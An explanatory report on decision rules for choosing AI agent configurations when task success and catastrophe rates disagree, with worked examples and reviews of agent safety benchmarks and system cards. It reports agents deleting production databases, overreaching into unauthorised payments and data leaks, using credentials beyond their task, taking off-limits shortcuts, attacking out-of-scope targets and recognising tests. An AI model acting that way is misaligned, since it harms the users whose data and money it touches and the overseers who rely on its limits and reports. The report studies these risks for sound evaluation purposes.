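# Decision rules for choosing AI configurations when average performance and tail safety disagree

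## What is being chosen, and when do the two measures conflict?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by acting through the software around it, for example by running commands, editing files or moving money. An organisation about to deploy one can usually choose among several versions. The two measurements that matter most for the choice are how many tasks a version completes and how often it does something disastrous. Often no version is best on both. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing which version to deploy from these measurements. Multi-criteria decision analysis, the branch of operations research that studies choices with conflicting objectives, includes several such rules, and they can select different versions from the same measurements.

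An incident in April 2026 illustrates the kind of disaster at issue. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment (a test version of the system) when it encountered a credential mismatch. It responded by deleting a storage volume, which erased the live database and the volume's backups in about nine seconds. The company was in chaos for about 30 hours. Railway, its hosting provider, later restored the data.

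### Configurations

In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, says the company was running "the best model the industry sells", with explicit safety rules in its project settings, anticipating the objection that a better model would have avoided the incident. Much of the cause lay outside the model. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account, although the work needed far less. Railway also said that the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately, while Railway's own dashboard delayed the same deletion for 48 hours. With a token limited to the test environment, the same model would probably have got an error message.

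An earlier incident also led to changes in the system around the model. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a user's live database during a code freeze. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system, and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

An organisation chooses a configuration, which is the complete agent as deployed: the model, the software around it (the harness), its prompt, tools, permissions and settings. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness more broadly, to include tools and permissions, and divides it into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, checks on outputs, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. This account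 helps explain why Crane's safety rules failed. Standing instructions are text that the model reads, and nothing enforces them. The system does enforce permissions, but these differ from sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach, so an agent with loose permissions can destroy data inside an intact sandbox.

Test results also depend on the whole configuration. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of mobile software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so these scores represent one success and six, and the sixfold ratio is unreliable. But the harness also made a difference on CORE-Bench, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for that benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. Safety results can change with the configuration too. OpenAI found that its models' measured tendency to break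 into systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research set-up, though that figure comes from a single evaluation and can't be assumed to apply elsewhere.

Choosing the best model first and then the best harness for it is safe only if models keep the same order in every harness, or harnesses keep the same order with every model. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four harnesses with four models on six benchmarks, added two systems in which model and harness came as a fixed pair, and collected 52,168 runs. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and with the benchmark. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same pattern across 66 configurations, but it used one run per task and unequal budgets, so its results don't show which component makes the difference. *HarnessRisk*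 (2026) found that changing the harness could change the success rate of attacks on one model by more than a factor of four, and in *AgentS4D* (2026) no harness was the safest with all five models. The candidates are therefore whole combinations, so three models, four harnesses and two permission policies give 24 candidates.

### Mean score, catastrophe rate and exposure

A configuration's mean score is its average performance over a set of tasks, usually the share it completes successfully. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this score weights all failures equally, so a formatting error and a deleted file each count as one failed task. The deleted file may not affect the score at all, since an agent can do damage and still reach a correct result. *HarnessRisk* found that unsafe behaviour frequently accompanied successful completion.

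A catastrophic action is one that does far more harm than a completed task is worth and is hard or impossible to undo. The PocketOS deletion qualifies despite the recovery, because of the 30 hours and because the customer could not reverse it alone. Whether an action is catastrophic depends on the system in which it is taken. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used, so the same command today would be closer to an ordinary mistake.

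The catastrophe rate is the probability that one task run includes a catastrophic action. It is a probability because an agent does not do the same thing every time. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that deployed agents nearly always pick their output partly at random, so a prompt that leads to harmless actions today may lead to unsafe ones tomorrow, and the unsafe sequences tend to be improbable. Tail safety is how a configuration behaves in these rare worst runs.

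A rate of catastrophes is cruder than a measure that grades every violation by its severity, but grading can understate the worst violations. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, on a scale where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Even the worst violation therefore counts only four times as much as a minor one, although losing a database is thousands of times worse. Counting catastrophes separately and estimating the harm each one does preserves that difference.

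How much a given catastrophe rate matters depends on exposure, the number of task runs the organisation will use the configuration for. If p is the catastrophe rate and N the exposure, the expected number of catastrophes is N × p, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N if the runs are independent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a team that runs the agent 1,000 times should expect one catastrophe on average and has a 63% chance of at least one. Aviation also states its rates relative to exposure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

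### Four configurations

In an invented example for comparing the rules, an organisation has four configurations to choose from. A is the most capable and acts most freely. B and C give up some performance for lower risk. D hands nearly every task back to a human.

| Configuration | Success rate | Catastrophe rate per run | Expected catastrophes in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
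| B | 84% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| C | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A success is worth $10 and an ordinary failure $0. A catastrophe costs L dollars, which is subtracted from whatever the run earned. If s is the success rate and p is the catastrophe rate, the expected value of one run is 10s − pL. A task that D hands back counts as an ordinary failure, which slightly undervalues D because the human may well complete it. The example also assumes the rates are known, although a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish by testing.

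### Dominance

Choosing between two options requires no decision rule when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the organisation also had a configuration E, with a success rate of 80% and a catastrophe rate of 1 in 5,000. B dominates E because it completes more tasks and causes fewer catastrophes, so B is the better choice however bad a catastrophe would be. A, B, C and D are all on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.

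*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, recommends checking for dominance first. If one option dominates all the others, the choice is made, though the manual considers this unlikely in practice. More often the check just shortens the list. The manual also advises asking whether a dominated option has some advantage that the measures leave out. E might be much cheaper to run, for instance. *Finding the Right Fit* found that cost varied with the harness as much as the score did. An organisation that cares about cost should add it as a third measure, and E may then return to the frontier.

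The two measures conflict for any two configurations on the frontier that have different results. Neither configuration dominates the other, so each must be better on one measure. Ranking the frontier from lowest to highest success rate therefore also ranks it from lowest to highest catastrophe rate. This follows from the definition of the frontier and does not show whether the more capable agents on the market are more dangerous. The most capable agent could also be the safest, in which case it would dominate the rest.

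### Four rules

The weighted rule chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of scores on the measures; here the weights are $10 for a success and minus L for a catastrophe. The lexicographic rule, in its safety-first form, compares options on catastrophe rate and uses the success rate only to break ties. The threshold rule discards every option whose catastrophe rate exceeds a fixed limit and takes the best performer among the rest. The veto rule rejects any option with a sufficiently bad result on one measure, whatever its other merits.

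| Rule | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | L = $100 | A |
| Weighted | L = $1,000 | B |
| Weighted | L = $100,000 | C |
| Weighted | L = $1,000,000 | D |
| Lexicographic (safety first) | none needed | D |
| Threshold | limit of 1 in 5,000 | B |
| Threshold | limit of 1 in 50,000 | C |
| Veto | blocks a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse, and a success rate under 50% | B or C remain; another rule must decide |

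Under the weighted rule with L at $1,000, a run of A is worth $9.00 − $1.00 = $8.00 on average, a run of B $8.40 − $0.10 = $8.30, a run of C $6.99, and a run of D $1.00. The weighted rule can pick any of the four, depending on L. The veto rule can act on any measure, so here it removes A for being dangerous and D for being nearly useless, but it does not rank B and C.

B wins twice in the table, under the weighted rule with L at $1,000 and under the threshold of 1 in 5,000, but for different reasons. Suppose A improved to succeed on 95% of tasks, with its catastrophe rate unchanged. With L still at $1,000, A's value would rise to $8.50 a run, and the weighted rule would switch to A. The threshold rule would still choose B, even if A completed every task.

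The weighted rule is compensatory, meaning that enough of one good can make up for a shortfall in another. The Government Analysis Function (2024), in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, warns users of such methods about this property because a single overall rating can conceal a poor result. A non-compensatory rule does not allow this trade-off. The lexicographic rule is the purest case, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a small example. An agent can take an action with an expected reward of 10 and no expected violation of its norms, accept a slight risk of violation for a reward of 15, or accept a somewhat larger risk for 20. Under the rule, the agent takes the first action, and would do so even if the other rewards were in the millions.

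The threshold rule is a mixture. It rejects any option whose catastrophe rate exceeds the limit, however well that option performs, but it ignores differences in safety among the options that remain. With the limit at 1 in 5,000, C gets no credit for a catastrophe rate ten times lower than B's. The rule would even rank two configurations within the limit equally if both succeeded on 84% of tasks and one were ten times safer, which is a good reason to remove dominated options beforehand. The Government Analysis Function describes a related mixture, which eliminates options that miss an absolute minimum on any measure and then makes a weighted comparison of the rest.

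Specialists disagree about which kind of rule should be the default. *Multi-criteria analysis* says that most public decisions admit trade-offs, with possible exceptions where ethical issues are central, and that non-compensatory methods are generally poor at telling real options apart. Rabanser and colleagues, writing about AI agents, instead set a hard constraint against any decline in safety. They average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a respectable average. That is a sound objection to a plain average of percentages, but it is weaker against the weighted rule with a realistic L. At a catastrophe rate of 1% and a loss of $100,000, each run costs $1,000 in expected harm, and no success rate can make up for that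 at $10 a task.

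## How often are the more capable configurations less safe?

The choice of rule matters most when no configuration is best on both measures. Evidence from 2026 on how often that happens is mixed. Some of the agents that complete the most tasks are among the least safe, but some new models complete more tasks than their predecessors and do less harm. The studies count many kinds of unsafe actions, many of them far less serious than a catastrophe, so they are better evidence of how configurations rank than of how often any of them would cause a disaster.

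### Twenty configurations on the same tasks

*AgentS4D* comes closest to the choice an organisation faces because it tests every combination of four harnesses and five models. The researchers started with 76 workplace tasks, each with a set of files and a document to produce, and made 328 test cases by planting hostile content in the material the agent would work with. In July 2026 they ran each of the 20 configurations once on every case, for a total of 6,560 runs, and checked separately whether the agent produced the document and whether it did anything unsafe.

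Agents did something unsafe in 4,461 runs (68.0%), and 97% of those runs still produced the document. Completion rates ranged from 87.5% to 98.5% across the configurations. The configuration with the highest completion rate, the Hermes harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, behaved unsafely in 89.78% of the runs it completed.

The 68% comes from a stress test in which every case contained hostile content, whereas most ordinary tasks presumably contain none. If such content appeared in 1 task in 10,000 and an agent mishandled it 68% of the time, unsafe runs from hostile content would occur about once in 15,000 tasks. *AgentS4D* measures how often agents mishandle hostile content, but not how often it appears in ordinary use. The ranking of the configurations is more likely than the rate to carry over to everyday use, since they all faced the same content.

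Only five of the 20 configurations are on the Pareto frontier:

| Configuration | Tasks completed (of 328) | Unsafe runs (of 328) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 323 | 294 |
| Claude Code with GPT-5.5 | 321 | 218 |
| Hermes with GPT-5.5 | 319 | 212 |
| Hermes with Qwen3.7-Plus | 317 | 168 |
| OpenClaw with Qwen3.7-Plus | 295 | 152 |

At least one of these five dominates each of the other 15, so an organisation choosing on these two results alone could discard those 15 without a decision rule. Among the five, the last gains in performance come with many more unsafe runs. Moving from Hermes with Qwen3.7-Plus to Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds 6 completed tasks and 126 unsafe runs.

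The 20 configurations in the same results form 190 pairs. In 115 of those pairs (61%), the configuration that completed more tasks also had more unsafe runs. In 74 pairs one configuration dominated the other, and one pair tied on both measures. If capability and safety were unrelated, the more capable configuration would be less safe in about half the pairs, so more capable configurations tend to be less safe here, but only weakly. Many of the pairs share a model or a harness, and the difference between 61% and half may be due to chance.

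Grouping the runs by model shows that the relationship is weak because models with similar completion rates were unsafe at very different rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks (96.7%) and was unsafe most often (83%), while Qwen3.7-Plus completed the fewest (91.4%) and was unsafe least often (49%), which fits a trade-off. But GPT-5.5 completed almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and was unsafe in 66% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about as few as Qwen3.7-Plus and was unsafe in 81%.

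The completion figures are a limited measure of capability, since some of the checks require little more than a readable file. In 117 of the 411 incomplete runs, missing records or technical failures also prevented a safety verdict, so part of the gap between configurations may be unrelated to capability. Each case was run only once, so a difference of six tasks could easily be luck. The unsafe verdicts cover a broad range of behavior, including destroying data and revealing details of the workspace, and for some kinds of harm an attempt counts even if the system blocked it.

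### Mistakes and overreach

Rabanser and colleagues studied how agents fail at ordinary tasks when, as in the PocketOS deletion, there is no attacker. They ran every task five times with each of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling. In the other, τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers.

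The detailed safety results come from τ-bench. A language model read each conversation and checked whether the agent had made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded a wrong amount, skipped an identity check, or let a customer get around company policy. The newest models broke these rules markedly less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models complied best. Larger models were also generally safer.

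On this evidence, capability and safety go together, but partly because of what the test counts as a violation. Every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. That is a failure of competence, so a model that is better at arithmetic and at applying a fare policy counts as safer almost by definition.

Written out, the severity-weighted safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use is:

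safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks has a safety score of 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks has the same score, 1 − 0.025 × 1 = 0.975. The safety score can therefore rise without severe violations becoming rarer. The researchers' reason for leaving safety out of their overall average also applies, to a lesser degree, within the safety score.

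They do report severe violations separately and found few in the newest models. But they used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors, and ran each task five times, for a total of 130 conversations per model. An agent with a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000, like configuration A in the example, would most likely show none in a sample that small. They also used a single harness for each benchmark, so their results compare models, not whole configurations.

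Agents can also do harm by doing too much. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as personal assistants with access to simulated services such as email, running each of 134 cases three times. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the best overall score, 76.0 out of 100, but scored 51.3 on the safety cases. GLM-5.1 came second overall with 74.7 and had the best safety score, 59.5.

Long and colleagues found that unsafe runs often resulted from over-execution. Capable agents gathered information aggressively, combined it across services and changed stored files, and in the process they leaked private data or altered things they should have left alone. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost points because they would work out the right action but stop before sending the email or submitting the form. GLM-5.2 had the second-best safety score but came fourth overall, and Claude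 Opus 4.8 came ninth.

This is suggestive evidence of a trade-off, but there are only 12 safety cases. A single case can move a model's safety score by 8.3 points, more than the gap between Kimi-K2.7-Code and GLM-5.1. The score also mixes task performance with safety, because it starts from the credit for completing the task and subtracts a penalty for each violation. Configuration D in the example, which hands nearly every task back to a human, would score about 10 out of 100 for safety under this formula even though it never causes a catastrophe.

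Systems in which one agent delegates work to others can show a similar pattern. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation in some hierarchies led to more unauthorised actions, even when they also improved completion. This conflict comes from how the agents are arranged and can arise without any change of model.

### Successive models from one developer

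Many organisations face the simpler choice of whether to replace their current model with its successor. Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards, and two of OpenAI's cards, published eight weeks apart, support opposite conclusions about whether the successor is safer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of accidental data destruction, in which the agent must complete a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes or other data planted by the testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwriting, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5. The two models tied at 0.44 on a combined measure that requires the agent both to avoid overwriting and to get the task right.

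If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. In the runs where they avoided this, Sol got the task right slightly more often (53% against 50%), so the two models tie overall. GPT-5.5 dominates Sol if only the overall score and the overwriting rate count, but Sol scores higher elsewhere, for example on OpenAI's benchmark of clinicians' questions.

A change in configuration may explain part of the gap. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting that told them to be careful about overwriting. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without that prompting and to act more autonomously. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 0.88 for GPT-5.5 includes the extra prompting, and it gives no sample size, so the five-point gap is weak evidence about the models themselves. But the gap is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user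 wanted more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, though still at low rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite result for the next flagship. OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted misaligned outcomes such as unauthorised payments, leaked data and destructive actions. Each task could be completed safely. Astra produced a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. For destructive actions alone, the rates were 0.0% and 2.9%. These figures are for the models without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The gap is narrower with that policy.

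| Model | Avoided overwriting data | Avoided it and got the task right | Misaligned outcomes in office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | 0.81 | 0.37 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 | 0.32 | 19.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 3.4% |

Sol dominated Terra on the overwriting test, where part of the danger is losing track of a complex task. But the smaller Terra was safer on the office tasks, mostly because it made fewer unauthorised transactions (24.6% against 38.0%). An organisation that had seen the results of only one test would have wrongly predicted which of the two was safer on the other.

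Astra performs better than Sol and is also safer. OpenAI calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and one test measured both performance and safety using very hard hacking exercises with an off-limits shortcut available. In the most recent version, run without production safeguards, Sol tried to use the shortcut in 59.6% of cases and solved 0.3% of the problems legitimately. Astra never tried to use it and solved 1.3% legitimately.

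This is good but not conclusive evidence that a more capable model can also be safer. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it knew it was being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and saw it attack targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but more for searching for credentials, the kind of step that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

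OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less useful than Sol's for detecting misbehaviour. If an organisation relies on monitoring that reasoning and counts its usefulness as a third measure, Astra no longer dominates Sol.

Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model up to that point. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that it was also less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 and attempted destructive behaviour in 0.3% of cases in one of Anthropic's tests. Two months later, Anthropic rated the newer Claude Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and roughly as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, and said that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

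Anthropic also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" but said that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released, as quoted in *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment chapter. The reason is that a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, which catastrophe rates alone do not capture. In the notation of the example, p falls while L rises. Exposure can rise too, because people give a better agent more to do. If a new model halves the catastrophe rate and the organisation then runs it on five times as many tasks, the expected number of catastrophes is 2.5 times as high.

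All of these comparisons go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the one for Astra.

### When to expect a conflict

The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that greater capability reduces harm from mistakes but increases harm from overreach. A more capable configuration tends to be safer, and may dominate, when the main risk is a mistake such as a wrong refund or an edit to the wrong version of a file. When the main risk is overreach, average performance and safety are more likely to conflict, because the persistence that helps an agent finish more tasks also leads it to exceed limits it should respect. None of the studies tests this explanation directly, but it fits both the airline results and the unsafe runs in *LiveClawBench*. If it is right, an organisation whose worst case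 is a deleted database or an unauthorised payment should expect more conflict than one whose worst case is a serious error in a report.

Dominance is also more likely between generations of a model than between settings of the same one. A developer can train a new model to be better on both measures, as OpenAI did with Astra. This is harder for an organisation adjusting an existing agent's permissions, since a permission that lets the agent finish more work usually lets it break more too. A change of instructions can be an exception. The Security Institute's change removed nearly all of the attacks it had seen, and if such a change does not reduce performance, the configuration that includes it dominates the one that does not.

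Having more candidates also makes it less likely that the best performer is the safest, even if capability and safety are unrelated. In that case, if there are no ties, the best performer is equally likely to hold any place in the safety ranking, so its chance of being the safest of n candidates is 1/n. That is one half for two candidates and 1 in 20 for twenty. The k-th best performer is on the frontier exactly when it is the safest of the top k, which has probability 1/k, so the frontier contains 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n configurations on average. For 20 candidates this comes to 3.6, not far below the five in *AgentS4D*.

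An organisation deciding whether to replace a model with its successor may therefore find that one of the two dominates, in which case the organisation needs no decision rule. An organisation comparing 24 combinations of model, harness and permissions should expect to discard most of them as dominated and still have about four to choose from.

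## When is it right to weigh performance against expected harm?

The weighted rule works well for choosing among the configurations on the frontier if the organisation can estimate at least roughly how much harm a catastrophe would do, and if losses add up from one run to the next. Its main justification is expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Many of its bad results come from weights that nobody has connected to real gains and losses.

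### Break-even losses

The break-even loss is the cost of a catastrophe, L, at which two configurations have equal expected value. In the example, where a success is worth $10, it is:

L = 10 × (difference in success rate) ÷ (difference in catastrophe rate)

A succeeds on 90% of tasks and B on 84%, so A earns $0.60 more per run. A also causes 9 more catastrophes per 10,000 runs. A is therefore better than B only if 0.0009 × L is less than $0.60, so L must be below about $667. The same calculation for B and C, and for C and D, gives the other limits.

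| Cost of a catastrophe (L) | Best configuration | The same cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under $667 | A | Under 67 |
| $667 to $15,556 | B | 67 to 1,556 |
| $15,556 to $600,000 | C | 1,556 to 60,000 |
| Over $600,000 | D | Over 60,000 |

The last column is possible because only the ratio between the two weights matters. An organisation that doesn't know what a completed task is worth in dollars can instead ask how many completed tasks it would give up to prevent one catastrophe.

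A rough estimate of a catastrophe's cost is often enough. An organisation that knows only that the cost would be between $20,000 and $500,000 should choose C, even though the upper figure is 25 times the lower one. If the plausible range crosses a limit where the best choice changes, the organisation should use the average cost, not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a deleted database can be restored, at a cost of $5,000, and a 10% chance that it can't, at a cost of $500,000. An organisation using the most likely cost would choose B, but the average is $54,500, so it should choose C. PocketOS got its data back, so its loss is a poor guide to the average cost of such deletions.

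Underestimating L usually costs more than overestimating it. Choosing C when B is better loses at most $1.40 a run, the value of the extra tasks B would have completed, while choosing B when C is better loses $16.60 a run if L is $200,000.

### The case for expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

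EU = Σ P(outcome) × U(outcome)

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The example uses dollars, which is reasonable as long as the sums are small compared with the organisation's resources.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out a long-run argument for maximising expected utility, along with its weaknesses. By the laws of large numbers, the average result of many independent, identical gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value of one. A common objection is that people make important decisions, such as whom to marry, only a few times. The argument applies better to an organisation that runs an agent 100,000 times, but how much better depends on the configuration. With A, the organisation should expect 100 catastrophes and would probably see between 80 and 120. With C, it should expect one, but has a 37%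 chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more, so its result could be far from the average.

The argument also assumes that runs are independent. Agent runs may not be, because one flaw in a prompt or interface can cause the same disaster in many of them. The expected number of catastrophes would be the same, but they would come in clusters.

A different argument applies even to a single choice. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few conditions, or axioms, on a chooser's preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Each configuration is a lottery in this sense. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives a version with these four main axioms:

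- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a 50% chance of B and otherwise C is at least as good as a 50% chance of A and otherwise C. The same holds for any other probability and any other lottery in place of C.

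Stefánsson adds a fifth axiom, often forgotten: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many steps of chance produce them. Choosers who satisfy the axioms act as if maximising expected utility, with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Violating an axiom can cost an organisation money. An organisation that preferred B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each switch and end up back at A with less money. Safety-first choice violates a different axiom, continuity, because under it no improvement in performance makes up for even a tiny increase in the catastrophe rate.

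The threshold rule violates independence, which implies that replacing part of an option with something worse can't improve it. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, the rule ranks D above A. But sending one task in ten to A and the rest to D gives a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000 and a success rate of 18%, so the rule ranks this mixture above D alone.

Independence is also the most disputed of the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. In Stefánsson's version, the first choice is between £2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of £2,500, and many people take the certain £2,400. The second is between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500, and many of the same people take the chance of £2,500. This violates independence because the second choice offers the same two options as the first, each with a 34% chance of being received and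 nothing otherwise. An organisation shows a similar pattern if it would pay far more to reduce a catastrophe rate from 1 in 100,000 to zero than to reduce a higher rate by the same amount.

According to Stefánsson, most economists still accept expected utility as a theory of how people should choose, while several philosophers think that Allais's pattern can be rational. If those philosophers are right, an organisation may give disasters more weight than their expected cost. The axioms don't determine L either, since an organisation could satisfy all of them while valuing its customers' database at $1.

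### When the weights can be added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows the value of an outcome to depend on its features in any way. The weighted rule also assumes that the value of a success and the harm of a catastrophe can be added together. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the theory for several criteria in the 1970s, and *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* showed that the commonly used additive form is a special case.

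Adding performance and harm into one score requires additive independence, which means that the chooser cares only about the probability of each result, not about which results occur together. Compare two agents that each succeed in half their runs and cause a catastrophe in half. The first agent causes its catastrophes only in runs that fail, and the second only in runs that succeed. Under an additive rule, the two are equally good. But an organisation would prefer the first if it sees no value in a finished report once the agent has deleted the database, because half of the first agent's runs produce a useful result and do no damage.

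A more general formula includes this interaction. Let x be 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise:

value of a run = 10x − Ly − cxy

Here c is the value a success loses when a catastrophe occurs in the same run. If the success becomes worthless, c is $10. Ignoring the interaction is then like understating L by at most $10, because successes lose value only in runs that include a catastrophe. This is negligible when L is in the thousands, so the additive form is a good approximation within a single run.

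Harm may not add up linearly across runs. A company might survive one deleted database but lose all its customers after the fifth, in which case five deletions do far more than five times the harm of one. An organisation in that position should compare the possible results of the whole deployment instead of multiplying the expected value of one run by the number of runs.

When there are three or more measures, the Government Analysis Function's guide advises analysts to watch for people who won't compare two criteria because "it depends" on another. For example, a finance manager asked how many completed tasks an unauthorised payment is worth might say that it depends on whether the bank can reverse it. The guide's preferred solution is to redefine the criteria. Here, the organisation could count reversible and irreversible payments separately, each with its own cost.

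### Weights on real stakes and weights on scores

Weights of $10 for a success and −L for a catastrophe represent real gains and losses. Many scoring systems instead convert each measure to a score between 0 and 1 and weight the scores by how important people think the measures are. The two procedures use the same arithmetic but can give very different results.

One problem is the upper limit on severity. If the worst possible action has a severity of 1, as in the safety score of Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of runs scores 0.99 for safety. If it also succeeds on 90% of tasks, and the organisation weights performance and safety equally, its total is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.945. B has a hundredth of the catastrophe rate but a lower total, about 0.920.

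Equal weights here imply that a catastrophe costs only $10, the value of one completed task, so they are less cautious than they sound. To represent an L of $1,000, safety would need 100 times the weight of performance, and for an L of $100,000 it would need 10,000 times. Few people would choose ratios this large by thinking about how important safety is.

Weighing performance against expected harm requires estimating how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as ranking them. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) use a weighted rule to decide which tools an agent may see. The rule penalizes each plan for using risky tools, and the penalty for an irreversible action is four times that for a reversible one. The operator then multiplies the penalties by a number reflecting its appetite for risk. Iyer and Babu argue that the exact penalties matter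 less than putting them in the right order with a large enough gap between them, which is reasonable for discouraging an agent from taking dangerous shortcuts. When choosing a configuration, however, the size of the gap can change which one is best. A catastrophe is worse than an ordinary failure whether L is $100 or $1,000, but A is best at $100 and B is best at $1,000.

Adding or removing an option can also change the other options' scores. A common method gives the best option on each measure a 1, the worst a 0, and the others proportionate scores in between. Suppose the organisation applies this method to A, B and C, weighting success at 30% and safety at 70%, and then adds D.

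| Configuration | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| D | – | 0.70 |

Adding D changes the winner from B to C, although nothing about B or C has changed. D has a success rate of only 10%, so including it widens the range of success rates from 20 percentage points to 80. Each point of success then contributes a quarter as much to the total, while the range of catastrophe rates hardly changes. The same weights therefore imply a catastrophe cost of about $4,700 without D and $18,700 with it, and the second figure is above the break-even loss between B and C.

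Researchers call such a change rank reversal. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, drew attention to it in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method in which people compare criteria and options in pairs. The options' scores on each criterion add up to 1, so adding an option changes the other options' scores. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, give an example in which one option beats another by 0.523 to 0.477 but loses by 0.321 to 0.346 after a third is added. They explain that the unit of measurement changed but the weights were not adjusted to match. If the analyst keeps the original unit or adjusts the weights to the new one, the first option stays ahead.

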